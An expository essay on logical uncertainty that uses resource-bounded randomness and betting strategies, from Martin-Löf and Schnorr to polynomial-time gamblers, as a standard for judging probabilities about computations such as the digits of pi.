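# Resource-bounded randomness as a standard for correct beliefs about computations

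## Why is uncertainty about a computation a problem for probability theory?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that follows from what a person already knows but would take too long to work out. The usual example is a remote digit of π. The definition of π determines the digit at decimal position $10^{100}$, but nobody has the computing power to find it in a reasonable time. Most people, if pressed, would say it has a 10% probability of being a 7. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan points out that this is odd, because no random process produces the digit. The 10% could not rest on a theorem either, because when Yuan wrote, nobody had proved that the ten digits appear equally often in the long run.

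Still, 10% looks right and 95% looks wrong. Ordinary probability theory cannot explain why, because its laws rule out the 10% in the first place. One family of answers, drawn from the theory of random sequences, counts a probability as correct if no test that runs within a stated limit on computation can find a fault in it.

Those laws work well for a different kind of ignorance, the kind that observation resolves. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) compares two reasons why someone who knows a computer's program might not know what it will output. The input may have come from a coin toss that nobody saw, in which case thinking harder won't help and somebody has to look at the coin. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, in which case that person can find the answer just by doing the calculation.

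Reasoning can gradually change a probability without any new observation of the world, as when someone judges whether a large number $N$ is prime. Roughly one in every $\ln N$ whole numbers near $N$ is prime ($\ln$ is the natural logarithm), so Yuan suggests $1/\ln N$ as a reasonable guess before testing any divisors. For a hundred-digit number, that is about 1 in 230. Someone who then notices that the number is odd should double the guess to 1 in 115, and after ruling out 3 and 5 as divisors should raise it to about 1 in 61.

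### The argument from 1 + 1 = 2

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability across logically related statements. In Yuan's version there are three laws. A trivially true statement has probability 1. Logically equivalent statements have the same probability. And for any two statements $A$ and $B$,

$$P(B) = P(B \text{ and } A) + P(B \text{ and not } A).$$

Suppose that $A$ implies $B$. Then "$B$ and $A$" is equivalent to $A$, so the equation $P(B) = P(B \text{ and } A) + P(B \text{ and not } A)$ becomes $P(B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A)$. The last term can't be negative, so $P(A) \leq P(B)$, which means that a statement can't be more probable than one it implies.

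Now let $\varphi$ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose it is true. Then a long enough calculation proves $\varphi$ using only ordinary arithmetic. Anything provable in arithmetic follows, within arithmetic, from any premise, so $\varphi$ follows from $1+1=2$. Hence $P(1+1=2) \leq P(\varphi)$, and anyone certain that $1+1=2$ must be equally certain of $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is false, the same argument applied to "not $\varphi$" shows that $P(\varphi)$ must be 0. A coherent reasoner who accepts arithmetic must therefore assign $\varphi$ probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

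Coherence allows some uncertainty about mathematics. By a theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, coherent beliefs that take a set of axioms as certain amount to a probability distribution over the axioms' models, the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. A statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute holds in some models and fails in others, so its probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the standard axioms of arithmetic, one such statement is that those axioms never lead to a contradiction. But a digit of π is the same in every model, so a coherent reasoner can doubt that arithmetic is consistent but must be certain of the $10^{100}$th digit of π. Mathematicians tend to be confident that arithmetic is consistent and unsure of the digit.

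### Why not just relax the laws?

The obvious response is that people aren't omniscient and that the laws are too strict. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Richard Pettigrew, 2020) gives the example of a student who has just learned to draw up truth tables and has to check the formula $((p \to q) \to p) \to p$. The formula is a logical truth, but nobody would call the student irrational for being unsure of it at first, or for growing more confident as each of the four rows comes out true.

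The laws are hard to relax because the arguments for them seem to cover this case too. One is the Dutch book argument, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, which concerns bets. Suppose that the digit is a 7 and that a reasoner assigns 10% to $\varphi$ and 90% to its negation. The reasoner then considers 89 cents a good price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is not a 7. Buying the ticket loses the reasoner 89 cents in every logically possible world, because π has the same digits in all of them.

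A second argument, due to James Joyce, replaces money with accuracy. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared error of a set of probabilities. A statement given probability $p$ contributes $(p-1)^2$ if it is true and $p^2$ if it is false, and lower scores are better. Since $\varphi$ is true, 10% scores 0.81 and 100% scores 0. Again, 100% does better than 10% in every possible world, so 10% seems to be simply a mistake.

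In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking found a gap in both arguments: the bookmaker has to know the digit to sell the right ticket. Had it been a 4, the bookmaker would have won by selling the reasoner the opposite ticket, which pays if the digit is a 7, for 9 cents. A bookmaker who hasn't done the calculation either can't tell which ticket to sell. Hacking therefore proposed to judge people only against the possibilities they have not yet ruled out for themselves, which may include impossible worlds. As Pettigrew develops the idea, someone who has not reasoned long enough may still have to consider a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes. A calculation then rules out worlds, much as an observation does.

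### From Good to Gaifman

The statistician I. J. Good had described this problem by 1950, before Hacking did. Good asked for a weaker form of coherence that a reasoner with limited resources could satisfy, and for a method that a machine could use to refine beliefs, even though it would never finish.

In 1967 Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, observed that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Garrabrant and colleagues also trace to Savage the requirement that a reasoner who knows nothing bearing on a statement assign it a probability that matches the rate at which similar statements are true.

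The same year, Hacking required people to be certain only of the logical truths they know to be logical truths, so $P(A) \leq P(B)$ is required only once the person knows that $A$ implies $B$. In 2004, Gaifman required coherence only across the limited set of sentences a reasoner is actually working with.

These proposals make 10% permissible but not correct. Someone who has ruled out none of the ten possible digits is coherent in Hacking's sense whether they spread belief evenly over the digits or put 95% on a 9 for no reason. Garrabrant and colleagues criticize the whole approach on these grounds, because it specifies what to do once one has proved an implication but not which probabilities to assign until then. Requiring beliefs to become coherent eventually doesn't solve the problem. If a program will output either 0 or 1 on some input, a reasoner could put 100% on both outputs until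 the program stops, correct the error then, and still count as coherent in the limit.

Pettigrew's partial remedy uses Good's theorem on the value of information to determine when a person deserves criticism for not having thought longer. This addresses Savage's worry about the effort of thinking, but it covers only how much to think, not what to believe in the meantime. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing in 2026, doubts more generally that a realistic replacement for the standard theory can be found. The standard theory treats everything a person knows as instantly accessible, and without that assumption there may be no description simpler than the details of how a particular mind works.

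### What would make a number right?

Kurt Gödel was willing to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. One example was the claim that, for every $n$, at least one digit between the $n$th and the $n^2$th digits of π is not zero. He wrote that the claim's probability converges toward 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger $n$. In a commentary, the logician George Boolos wondered whether it makes sense to ask at which $n$ the probability passes 0.999. Andrew MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, starts from Gödel's example and Boolos's question and asks whether there are right and wrong ways to assign such probabilities.

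Learning the answer doesn't by itself settle what probability was correct beforehand. In 2016 the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was a standard example of an unproved statement with a good deal of evidence for it. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with the AI model Claude, and two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). So the hypothesis is true, and it followed from the axioms all along, but that doesn't tell us whether the correct probability in 2016 was 90% or 99%. If the correct probability is the one closest to the truth, 99% beats 90%, but 100% beats both, so this standard again requires omniscience.

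MacFie concludes that one can't meaningfully judge a probability for a problem with only one input, because the best output is the true answer. One has to judge a method by the probabilities it assigns across many questions.

The oldest such standard is calibration. A reasoner is calibrated if about a fraction $p$ of the statements they assign probability $p$ are true. Assigning 10% to the claim that a remote digit of π is a 7 is calibrated if about one in ten of those digits is a 7. But much worse beliefs can also be calibrated.

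Ann and Bob assign probabilities to a thousand statements, each claiming that a particular hundred-digit number is even. Exactly 500 of the statements are true. Ann assigns 50% to every statement, so she is perfectly calibrated, although she could have settled each one by checking the last digit. Bob checks the last digit but is underconfident, assigning 90% when it is even and 10% when it is odd. All the statements he assigns 90% are true and all those he assigns 10% are false, so he is miscalibrated, and Ann is the better forecaster by calibration alone.

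The Brier score puts them in a more sensible order: Ann gets 0.25 and Bob 0.01. It also gives no reward for shading one's opinion. If a fraction $y$ of some group of statements is true and a forecaster says $x$ for each, the average score is

$$y(1-x)^2 + (1-y)x^2,$$

whose derivative in $x$ is $2(x-y)$, so the score is lowest at $x=y$. With sevens making up a tenth of the digits, saying 10% every time scores 0.09, saying 0% scores 0.10, and saying 50% scores 0.25.

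But someone who computes every digit scores 0, so without a limit on computing the Brier score, too, favours omniscience. MacFie's way out is to fix a budget and look for the best average score among the methods that stay within it. The customary budget is polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length $n$ never exceeds some fixed power of $n$, up to a constant factor. An algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million of them for an input of length 100 and eight million for one of length 200. An algorithm that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$ for the first and about $10^{60}$ for the second. The position $10^{100}$ takes only 101 digits to write down, whereas the known ways of finding the digit of π at that position need upward of $10^{100}$ steps. (Where questions come in a numbered list, some theories measure the budget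 against a question's place in the list instead of its length.)

Limiting the forecaster's computation still leaves open who checks the forecasts. Ann's fault can be exposed by a selection rule, a procedure that picks statements without being told whether they are true. One such rule keeps only the numbers that end in an even digit. Ann assigned 50% to all 500 of these statements, and all 500 are true. This rule takes almost no computation. For someone who assigns 10% to "this remote digit of π is a 7", picking every third digit, or every digit that comes after two zeros, would presumably give sevens about a tenth of the time and reveal no fault. But a rule that computes each digit first and keeps only the sevens would expose this forecaster too, because every statement it keeps is true.

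If any rule may be used to test a belief, only probabilities of 0 and 1 pass, as the argument from $1+1=2$ concluded. Ann's 50% passes too if the overall tally is the only test. A usable standard has to allow the rule that exposes Ann's error but exclude the one that computes π. A similar limit has to apply to Hacking's bookmaker, who could profit only by knowing the digit. The standard must therefore specify which tests a belief has to pass.

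## How can a fixed sequence be random to a bounded reasoner?

Mathematicians faced the problem of choosing tests long before anyone applied it to beliefs about computations. Zaffora Blando (2015), in *From von Mises’ Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*, compares two records of fifty coin tosses, one irregular and one that alternates 0101 throughout. A fair coin produces each with probability $2^{-50}$, yet few people would believe that the alternating one came from a coin. The theory of random sequences gives a precise account of why the alternating record doesn't seem random. When the tests have a time limit, the theory also defines a sense in which a sequence can be random even though a calculation fixes every member of it.

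The sequences below are infinite and consist of 0s and 1s. A 1 can stand for heads, or for "this digit of π is a 7". The probability of a 1 is $p$.

### Selection rules and Ville's objection

In 1919 the mathematician Richard von Mises defined a random sequence, which he called a collective, by two conditions. First, the proportion of 1s among the first $n$ members must approach a limit $p$ as $n$ grows. Second, the proportion must approach the same $p$ in every infinite subsequence picked out by a rule that decides whether to include each member by looking only at the earlier ones. The alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... fails the second condition because the rule "take every member that follows a 0" picks only 1s. Von Mises thought of this condition as ruling out gambling systems, since no way of choosing when to bet improves the odds.

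He didn't say exactly which rules count. If every mathematical function counts, no sequence qualifies (unless $p$ is 0 or 1), because for any sequence some function includes exactly the 1s. Abraham Wald showed in 1937 that qualifying sequences exist for any countable list of rules. For a single rule, a coin of bias $p$ has probability zero of producing a sequence in which the included terms have the wrong frequency of 1s. The probability that this happens for at least one rule on a countable list is also zero, so almost every sequence of tosses qualifies. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed a natural list, the rules that a computer program can carry out.

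Church's list is too generous for logical uncertainty, because it includes the rule that computes π and keeps only the sevens.

It is also too weak in another respect. In 1939 Jean Ville showed how to construct, for any countable list of selection rules, a sequence that has frequency 1/2 in every subsequence the rules pick out, but in which no initial segment contains more 0s than 1s. In tosses of a fair coin, 0s and 1s each take the lead infinitely often, with probability 1.

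A gambler can exploit this. Someone who starts with a dollar and stakes a dollar on 1 at every toss, at even odds, always holds

$$1 + (\text{number of 1s}) - (\text{number of 0s})$$

dollars, and so never goes broke on Ville's sequence. If the lead of the 1s grows without bound, so does the gambler's fortune. If it doesn't, the lead keeps returning to some value below which it never drops again, and the gambler can wait for those moments and stake everything on a 1. The frequencies don't reveal a slowly growing lead. A lead of 1,000 after a million tosses only raises the proportion of 1s to 50.05%.

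Whether that is a fault in the sequence depends on how one interprets probability. For von Mises a probability was only a long-run frequency, so it didn't matter from which side the running frequency approached it. The logician Michiel van Lambalgen (1987), in *A New Start*, thinks that almost none of the objections to von Mises were cogent. Zaffora Blando agrees that the criticisms of von Mises's definition of randomness persuade only people who already reject his interpretation of probability. But someone who treats $p$ as fair betting odds, as the arguments for coherence do, has good reason to worry about a gambler who gets rich at those odds.

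### Martin-Löf's tests

Unless $p$ is 0 or 1, no sequence obeys every law that holds with probability 1. For any sequence $X$, the law "the outcome is not $X$" holds with probability 1, and $X$ breaks it. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf required a random sequence to obey only the laws that have an effective proof, meaning that a program can list ever smaller sets that each contain all the violations.

To state this exactly, write $[w]$ for the set of all infinite sequences that begin with the finite string $w$. If $w$ contains $a$ ones and $b$ zeros, a coin of bias $p$ produces a sequence in $[w]$ with probability

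$$\mu_p[w] = p^a(1-p)^b.$$

A Martin-Löf test for $p$ is a series of nested sets $U_1 \supseteq U_2 \supseteq \dots$ with two properties. A single program, given $n$, lists strings $w_1, w_2, \dots$ such that $U_n$ is the union of the sets $[w_i]$. And

$$\mu_p(U_n) \leq 2^{-n} \quad \text{for every } n.$$

A sequence fails the test if it lies in all of the $U_n$, and it is Martin-Löf random for $p$ if it fails no test. (The number $p$ must itself be computable, meaning that a program can approximate it as closely as one likes.)

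$U_n$ is what statisticians call a rejection region. A coin of bias $p$ produces a sequence in $U_7$ less than 1% of the time. For a fair coin, $U_n$ can be the set of sequences that begin with $n$ ones, and the sequence 1111… then fails because it is in every $U_n$. For a coin with $p = 0.9$, those sets are too large, but the sets of sequences that begin with $7n$ ones are small enough, since $0.9^7$ is about 0.48, which is below 1/2.

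Martin-Löf also proved that a universal test exists, a single test that every non-random sequence fails. No computable sequence is Martin-Löf random. If a program computes $X$, let $U_n$ be the set of sequences that agree with $X$ for long enough that the set has probability below $2^{-n}$. These sets form a test, and $X$ fails it because $X$ is in every $U_n$. Van Lambalgen points out that some random sequences are nevertheless close to computable, in that a machine can produce them if it may correct each member a finite number of times.

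### Betting strategies

Ville's gambler leads to another definition. A betting strategy, or martingale, for a coin of bias $p$ is a function $d$ that gives the gambler's capital after each finite string of outcomes. Capital is never negative, and the odds are fair:

$$d(w) = p\,d(w1) + (1-p)\,d(w0).$$

Here $w1$ is the string $w$ followed by a 1. At these odds, a winning stake $s$ pays back $s/p$ if it was on 1 and $s/(1-p)$ if it was on 0. The gambler succeeds on a sequence $X$ if the capital along $X$ exceeds every bound. Ville proved that if a coin has bias $p$, a gambler has at most a $1/K$ chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by $K$, so a large gain is evidence against $p$.

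In the sequence 001001001…, the overall frequency of 1s exactly matches $p = 1/3$, so a simple count reveals no error. A gambler who suspects the pattern can bet half the current capital that it will continue. Each win on 0 then multiplies the capital by 1.25, and each win on 1 doubles it.

| Toss | Bet | Stake | Outcome | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | $1.00 |
| 1 | on 0 | $0.50 | 0 | $1.25 |
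| 2 | on 0 | $0.63 | 0 | $1.56 |
| 3 | on 1 | $0.78 | 1 | $3.13 |
| 4 | on 0 | $1.56 | 0 | $3.91 |
| 5 | on 0 | $1.95 | 0 | $4.88 |
| 6 | on 1 | $2.44 | 1 | $9.77 |

After 30 tosses the dollar has become about $88,800. If the sequence had come from a coin with $p = 1/3$, the chance of ever reaching that much would have been at most one in 88,800. The same bound holds if $p$ changes from bet to bet, as it does when a forecaster announces a new probability each day.

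A third definition, based on compression, calls a sequence random if, for every $n$, no program much shorter than its first $n$ members can print them. Buss, Cenzer and Remmel, in *Sub-computable Bounded Randomness*, credit Claus-Peter Schnorr with proving that tests, compression and betting all define Martin-Löf's class of random sequences.

Schnorr was nevertheless unhappy with that class. The program in a Martin-Löf test lists the pieces of $U_n$ one after another, and we may never be able to tell how much probability is still to come. The matching betting strategies have the same defect, because a program can only approximate the capital from below, so nobody could actually place the bets. In 1971 Schnorr proposed a stricter definition of a test, which requires that a program can compute the probability of each $U_n$ to any precision. Fewer procedures then count as tests, so more sequences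 pass. For each such test, some computable sequence passes it, but no computable sequence passes all of them, and there is no universal test. Schnorr regarded the computable examples as an advantage, because they let us construct a model of the law being tested. Van Lambalgen is less impressed, since a computable example can still be far too complicated to picture.

Zaffora Blando finds Schnorr's critique inconclusive and recommends working with several definitions of randomness. But the critique's main idea, that a test must be something a gambler can carry out, is hard to avoid for logical uncertainty. If we accept it, we should also ask how much time the gambler has.

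### Limiting the gambler's time

Schnorr had already considered gamblers with a time limit. Suppose a gambler has about $n^k$ steps to choose a stake for the $n$th bet, for some fixed $k$. A sequence is $n^k$-random for $p$ if no such gambler succeeds on it.

Unlike Martin-Löf random sequences, $n^k$-random sequences can be computable. To construct one, we list all the programs that could choose stakes, and stop any program that exceeds its time limit. We divide a dollar among them, giving the $i$th program $2^{-i}$ dollars, and let it start betting at position $2^i$, so that only about $\log_2 n$ programs are active at position $n$. At each position in turn, we compute the total the programs would hold after a 0 and after a 1, and pick a value that doesn't increase the total. Such a value always exists because the current total is a weighted average of the two possible totals.

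The total therefore never rises above a dollar, and the $i$th program can never multiply its initial stake by more than $2^i$, so no program's winnings grow without limit.

Suppose the construction has only two gamblers, Ada and Ben, who start with 50 cents each and bet on a fair coin. Ada always stakes half her money on 1. Ben sits out the first round, then always stakes half of his on a repeat of the last outcome. The rule produces 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and their combined money falls from a dollar to 75 cents, then 63, 31, 28 and 23.

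Finding the $n$th member means simulating about $\log n$ programs for up to $n^k$ steps at each of $n$ positions. This takes roughly $n^{k+1}\log n$ steps plus some bookkeeping, so a gambler with $n^{k+2}$ steps can recompute the sequence and win every bet. The sequence is therefore random to one gambler but completely predictable to another with somewhat more time. The proof requires no assumption about which problems are hard.

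Time-limited randomness also prevents fast selection rules from finding subsequences with a different frequency of 1s. If a fast rule picked out a subsequence in which 1s kept making up noticeably more than a fraction $p$, a gambler could bet a small part of their capital on 1 at each selected place and increase it without limit, so the sequence would not be random. In an $n^k$-random sequence for $p = 0.1$, every selection rule that runs within about the same time therefore finds 1s a tenth of the time. A reasoner with no more time than that who assigns 10% to a 1 at every position is making no mistake that they could find.

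Jack Lutz turned this into a way of measuring classes of problems. A set of yes-or-no questions becomes a sequence when the questions are numbered and each answer is written as 1 for yes or 0 for no. Questions of length $m$ are near position $2^m$, so a time limit polynomial in the position is exponential in the question's length. A class of sequences has measure zero if a single polynomial-time gambler succeeds on all of them. The class of problems solvable in time $2^{cm}$ for some constant $c$ does not have measure zero, but the class of problems solvable in time polynomial in $m$ does. In 1997 Klaus Ambos-Spies, Sebastiaan Terwijn and Xizhong Zheng showed that a class has measure zero exactly when, for some $k$, it contains no $n^k$-random sequence.

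### What the time limit breaks

Tests, compression and betting identify the same sequences as random when time is unlimited, but not necessarily when it is limited. One reason is that a time-limited class of tests usually has no universal test of its own, because simulating every test in the class takes more time than the class allows.

Ker-I Ko defined randomness for polynomial time and polynomial space (memory) using tests and compression. Buss and colleagues report that the test and compression definitions agree for polynomial space. For polynomial time, Yongge Wang proved in 2000 that a sequence can be random in Ko's sense without being random in Lutz's betting sense, and vice versa.

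Betting definitions of randomness differ in what counts as success. Lutz requires only that the gambler's capital exceed every bound at some point. Schnorr also requires that it rise above some efficiently computable growth curve infinitely often, and a stricter version, after Stuart Kurtz, requires that it stay above the curve from some point on. The stricter the requirement for success, the more sequences are random. Wang showed that the three notions differ under a polynomial time limit but agree for computable sequences. Given a computable sequence and a successful gambler, one can compute how fast the capital grows and choose a curve that grows slowly enough. The gambler can keep the capital from falling back by setting aside part of each large win, a device that Cenzer and Remmel also use in *Sub-computable Bounded Pseudo-Randomness*. Every sequence of answers to computational questions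 is computable, so these differences don't matter for logical uncertainty.

Buss and colleagues restore the agreement between all three approaches by giving gamblers a deadline. A gambler has to reach $2^n$ dollars by time $f(n)$, for every $n$, where $f$ belongs to the same limited class as the gambler. They do this for polynomial space and for primitive recursive functions, a very large class containing nearly every function used in practice.

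A gambler who misses one deadline has failed, so a random sequence only has to make each gambler miss once and can be predictable the rest of the time. Buss and colleagues construct a computable sequence that is random in this sense although its proportion of 0s does not tend to one half. They also show that a sequence random in this sense can be computed in about $n^{\epsilon \log n}$ steps, far fewer than primitive recursive gamblers may use. This definition is too weak as a standard for beliefs, because it would count 50% as correct even for a sequence with a different frequency. Lutz's version, which has no deadline, is the better choice here.

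Another classical result, van Lambalgen's theorem, concerns two sequences merged by taking members from each in turn. The merged sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when one of the two is random and the other is random even to gamblers who can look up the first. Under the deadline definitions, only one direction of the theorem holds, and Buss and colleagues correct an earlier claim that both do.

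### Pseudorandomness in cryptography

A time-limited gambler can't predict the sequence constructed above because computing it takes longer than the gambler has. Cryptographers need a stronger kind of unpredictability, because an ordinary computer has to produce the random-looking string quickly and an attacker may spend far more time analyzing it than the computer spent producing it.

Their definition goes back to Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali in the early 1980s. A pseudorandom generator $G$ is a polynomial-time program that stretches a random string of $m$ bits, the seed, into a longer one. For every polynomial-time algorithm $D$ that tries to tell the difference, which may toss coins, the gap

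$$\left|\Pr[D(G(\text{seed})) = 1] - \Pr[D(\text{truly random string}) = 1]\right|$$

must shrink faster than $1/m^c$ for every constant $c$. $D$ may take $m^{10}$ steps even if $G$ takes only $m^2$.

This definition applies to a distribution over finite strings and assumes that the attacker doesn't know the seed. No single finite string can be pseudorandom, because an algorithm with that string written into it can recognise it immediately. An $n^k$-random sequence has no secret seed, so its program can be public and the sequence is still random to anyone without the time to run the program.

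Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs, and the usual candidate is multiplying two large primes. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions are easy to check. To see why, suppose that P = NP and that $G$ turns $m$ bits into $2m$. Checking that a given seed produces a given string is easy, so deciding whether any such seed exists would be easy too. At most one in $2^m$ strings of length $2m$ has such a seed, so an attacker could use this test to tell $G$'s outputs from random strings and would almost never be wrong.

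P versus NP was still open in late November 2026. Only a proof of P = NP with a practical algorithm would justify the 28 November warning in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) that a solution would put everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets at risk. A proof that P ≠ NP would not establish that one-way functions exist, because a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on typical inputs.

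*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that another hardness assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, has been refuted. Researchers had used it since 1999 to derive many other hardness results. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables, for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that takes about $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps. This is still far from polynomial, so it doesn't refute P ≠ NP or the existence of one-way functions.

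A month later Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The result implies that computing the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix by additions and multiplications takes more operations than any fixed power of $n$. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP is an example of logical uncertainty. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after the October result, then raised it to 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

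Encryption in practice rests on more specific assumptions. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports on four papers Anthropic released about lattice problems, which underlie new encryption standards. One describes a new attack for quantum computers that poses no immediate threat, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. Such evidence can make an assumption more or less plausible without proving it.

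### Tests with little memory

Results about limited memory need fewer assumptions. *Taking Passes at NP Versus L* (2011), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, states Noam Nisan's theorem that, for some constant $c > 0$, a generator can turn $\ell^2$ random bits into $\ell\,2^{c\ell}$ bits that look random to any machine with $c\ell$ bits of memory that reads them once, in order. The machine's probabilities differ from those on truly random bits by a total of at most $2^{-c\ell}$. If $c$ were one half, then for $\ell = 40$ a seed of 1,600 bits would yield about 42 million bits, and the total difference for a machine with 20 bits of memory would be at most about one in a million. The theorem is fully proved, but it applies only to machines that don't reread the output.

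In October 2026 OpenAI proved that L = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and BPL is the same class for programs that may toss coins and make occasional errors. The equality means that any such program can be replaced by one that tosses no coins and uses at most a constant factor more memory. Hoza's *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation* had described it as a common conjecture. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI has since added a proof in Lean.

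Tossing coins therefore no longer helps a tester with logarithmic memory decide a property of a finite string that it can reread. Coins can matter in other settings. Zaffora Blando explains that Samuel Buss and Mia Minnes recovered Martin-Löf's definition by letting Schnorr's computable gamblers, which have no limit on time or memory, toss coins. A logarithmic-memory program can also estimate without coins where a random walk on a network is likely to end up, so a reasoner with that little memory can work out some probabilities that previously seemed to require random sampling.

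The theorem does not show that any particular sequence is random, and it does not provide one-way functions. It also does not cover polynomial-time tests, which matter most for logical uncertainty. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes the theorem as falling short of P = BPP, the corresponding conjecture for time.

### The digits of π

A gambler with time polynomial in $n$ can compute the $n$th digit of π, so the digit is not random to that gambler. Good algorithms find the first $n$ digits in not much more than $n$ steps. Suppose someone takes bets on whether each decimal is a 7, at odds that would be fair if the chance were 10%. A gambler who computes each digit and stakes everything on the right answer multiplies their capital by 10 at every 7 and by 10/9 at every other digit. The first hundred decimals contain eight 7s, so a dollar becomes about 1.6 trillion dollars.

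Much less is known about gamblers who can't do the computation. Johann Lambert proved in the 1760s that π is irrational, so its digits never settle into a repeating pattern and at least two of the ten must appear infinitely often. But irrationality doesn't determine how often each digit appears. Equal frequencies were unproved when Yuan wrote in 2016, and none of the 2026 theorems described above implies them. A stronger property, normality, requires every block of digits to appear as often as every other block of the same length. Schnorr and Hermann Stimm showed in 1972 that a sequence is normal exactly when no gambler with a fixed, finite memory succeeds on it, so proving that π's digits are random even to these gamblers would require proving that they are normal.

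With a little more memory and enough time, a gambler can win every bet on the binary digits of π. Chee Yap proved in 2010 that a program can find the $n$th binary digit with memory proportional to $\log n$, so a gambler with that much memory can run the program before each bet.

Now suppose the $n$th question is about the digit at position $2^n$, and the time limit is still polynomial in $n$. By question 333 the position has passed $10^{100}$. The known methods need at least about $2^n$ steps, which is too many for the gambler, so a probability of 10% for a 7 may well pass every test that can be run within the limit. But nobody has ruled out a faster method. By Yap's theorem, the binary digit at position $2^n$ can be computed with memory proportional to $n$. If every problem solvable in polynomial memory were also solvable in polynomial time, this digit could be computed in polynomial time.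 A proof that it looks random to all polynomial-time gamblers would therefore also prove that some problems solvable in polynomial memory can't be solved in polynomial time, which is a major conjecture.

The positions can be spaced much further apart with the Ackermann function, which grows faster than every primitive recursive function. In its usual form, Ackermann(3,3) is 61, while Ackermann(4,4) has far too many digits for anyone to write down. If the $n$th question is about the digit at position Ackermann($n$,$n$), even a gambler with $2^{2^n}$ steps could compute that digit only with a shortcut that nobody has found.

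## When is a series of forecasts correct?

In most lists of questions, the right probability varies from question to question. By the $1/\ln N$ rule, for example, a number with two hundred digits is about half as likely to be prime as one with a hundred. No single $p$ gives the expected frequency of primes in such a list, but we can still compare the actual frequency with the average forecast.

The statistician Philip Dawid worked out this comparison in the 1980s, using the weather as the example. A forecaster announces a probability $p_n$ that it will rain on day $n$, then sees whether it did ($y_n = 1$) or not ($y_n = 0$). A selection rule can now use the forecasts up to $p_n$ as well as the earlier outcomes. Write $S_n$ for the set of days up to day $n$ that the rule includes. The forecaster is calibrated on this selection if

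$$\frac{1}{|S_n|}\sum_{i \in S_n} (y_i - p_i) \to 0,$$

or if the rule includes only finitely many days. When the forecast never changes, this is von Mises's condition on subsequences.

A rule that includes the days with a forecast near 30% tests ordinary calibration. Other rules can expose forecasters who are calibrated only in that sense. Suppose that rain follows a rainy day two thirds of the time and a dry day one third of the time, so that half of all days are rainy. A forecaster who has seen $r$ rainy days out of $n$ announces $(r+1)/(n+2)$ for the next one. These forecasts soon settle near 50%, the overall frequency of rain. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), tests a forecaster of this kind with the rule "include each day that follows a rainy one". In this example, it rains on two thirds of the days the rule includes.

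Dawid proved that if the outcomes are drawn from the forecaster's own probabilities, the forecaster is calibrated under any given selection rule with probability 1. Wald's argument extends this result to all computable selection rules at once. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, made calibration the criterion for valid forecasts. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, calls a forecaster computably calibrated on a sequence if no computable selection rule reveals an error.

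A gambler can profit from any such error. Suppose that on the included days it rains 10 percentage points more often than forecast. For each dollar in hand, the gambler buys 0.05 of a ticket that costs $p_n$ and pays a dollar if it rains, which multiplies the gambler's capital by $1 + 0.05(y_n - p_n)$. Since $\ln(1+t) \geq t - t^2$ for $t \geq -1/2$, the logarithm of the capital after $n$ included days is at least

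$$0.05 \times 0.1\,n - 0.05^2\,n = 0.0025\,n.$$

After 10,000 such days, a dollar has become at least $72 billion. Vovk and Shafer (2003), in *Kolmogorov's contributions to the foundations of probability*, use this argument to show that a gambler can get exponentially rich whenever the average error does not go to zero. The converse is false, because in Ville's example a gambler can get rich even though the average error goes to zero. Requiring that no gambler can get rich is therefore a stricter standard than requiring the average error to go to zero.

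### Judging only the forecasts that were made

We can define randomness relative to a forecaster by keeping the earlier definition of a betting strategy, but setting each day's odds by the forecast $p_n$ and letting the gambler see the record so far of forecasts and outcomes, $p_1, y_1, p_2, y_2, \dots$. Vovk and Shen, in *Prequential Randomness*, call a record random if no gambler gets unboundedly rich on it, and they use the gamblers that correspond to Martin-Löf's tests. When a computable rule generates the forecasts from earlier outcomes, the definition reduces to Martin-Löf randomness for the probabilities that the rule defines. Using polynomial-time gamblers instead gives a standard for a bounded reasoner.

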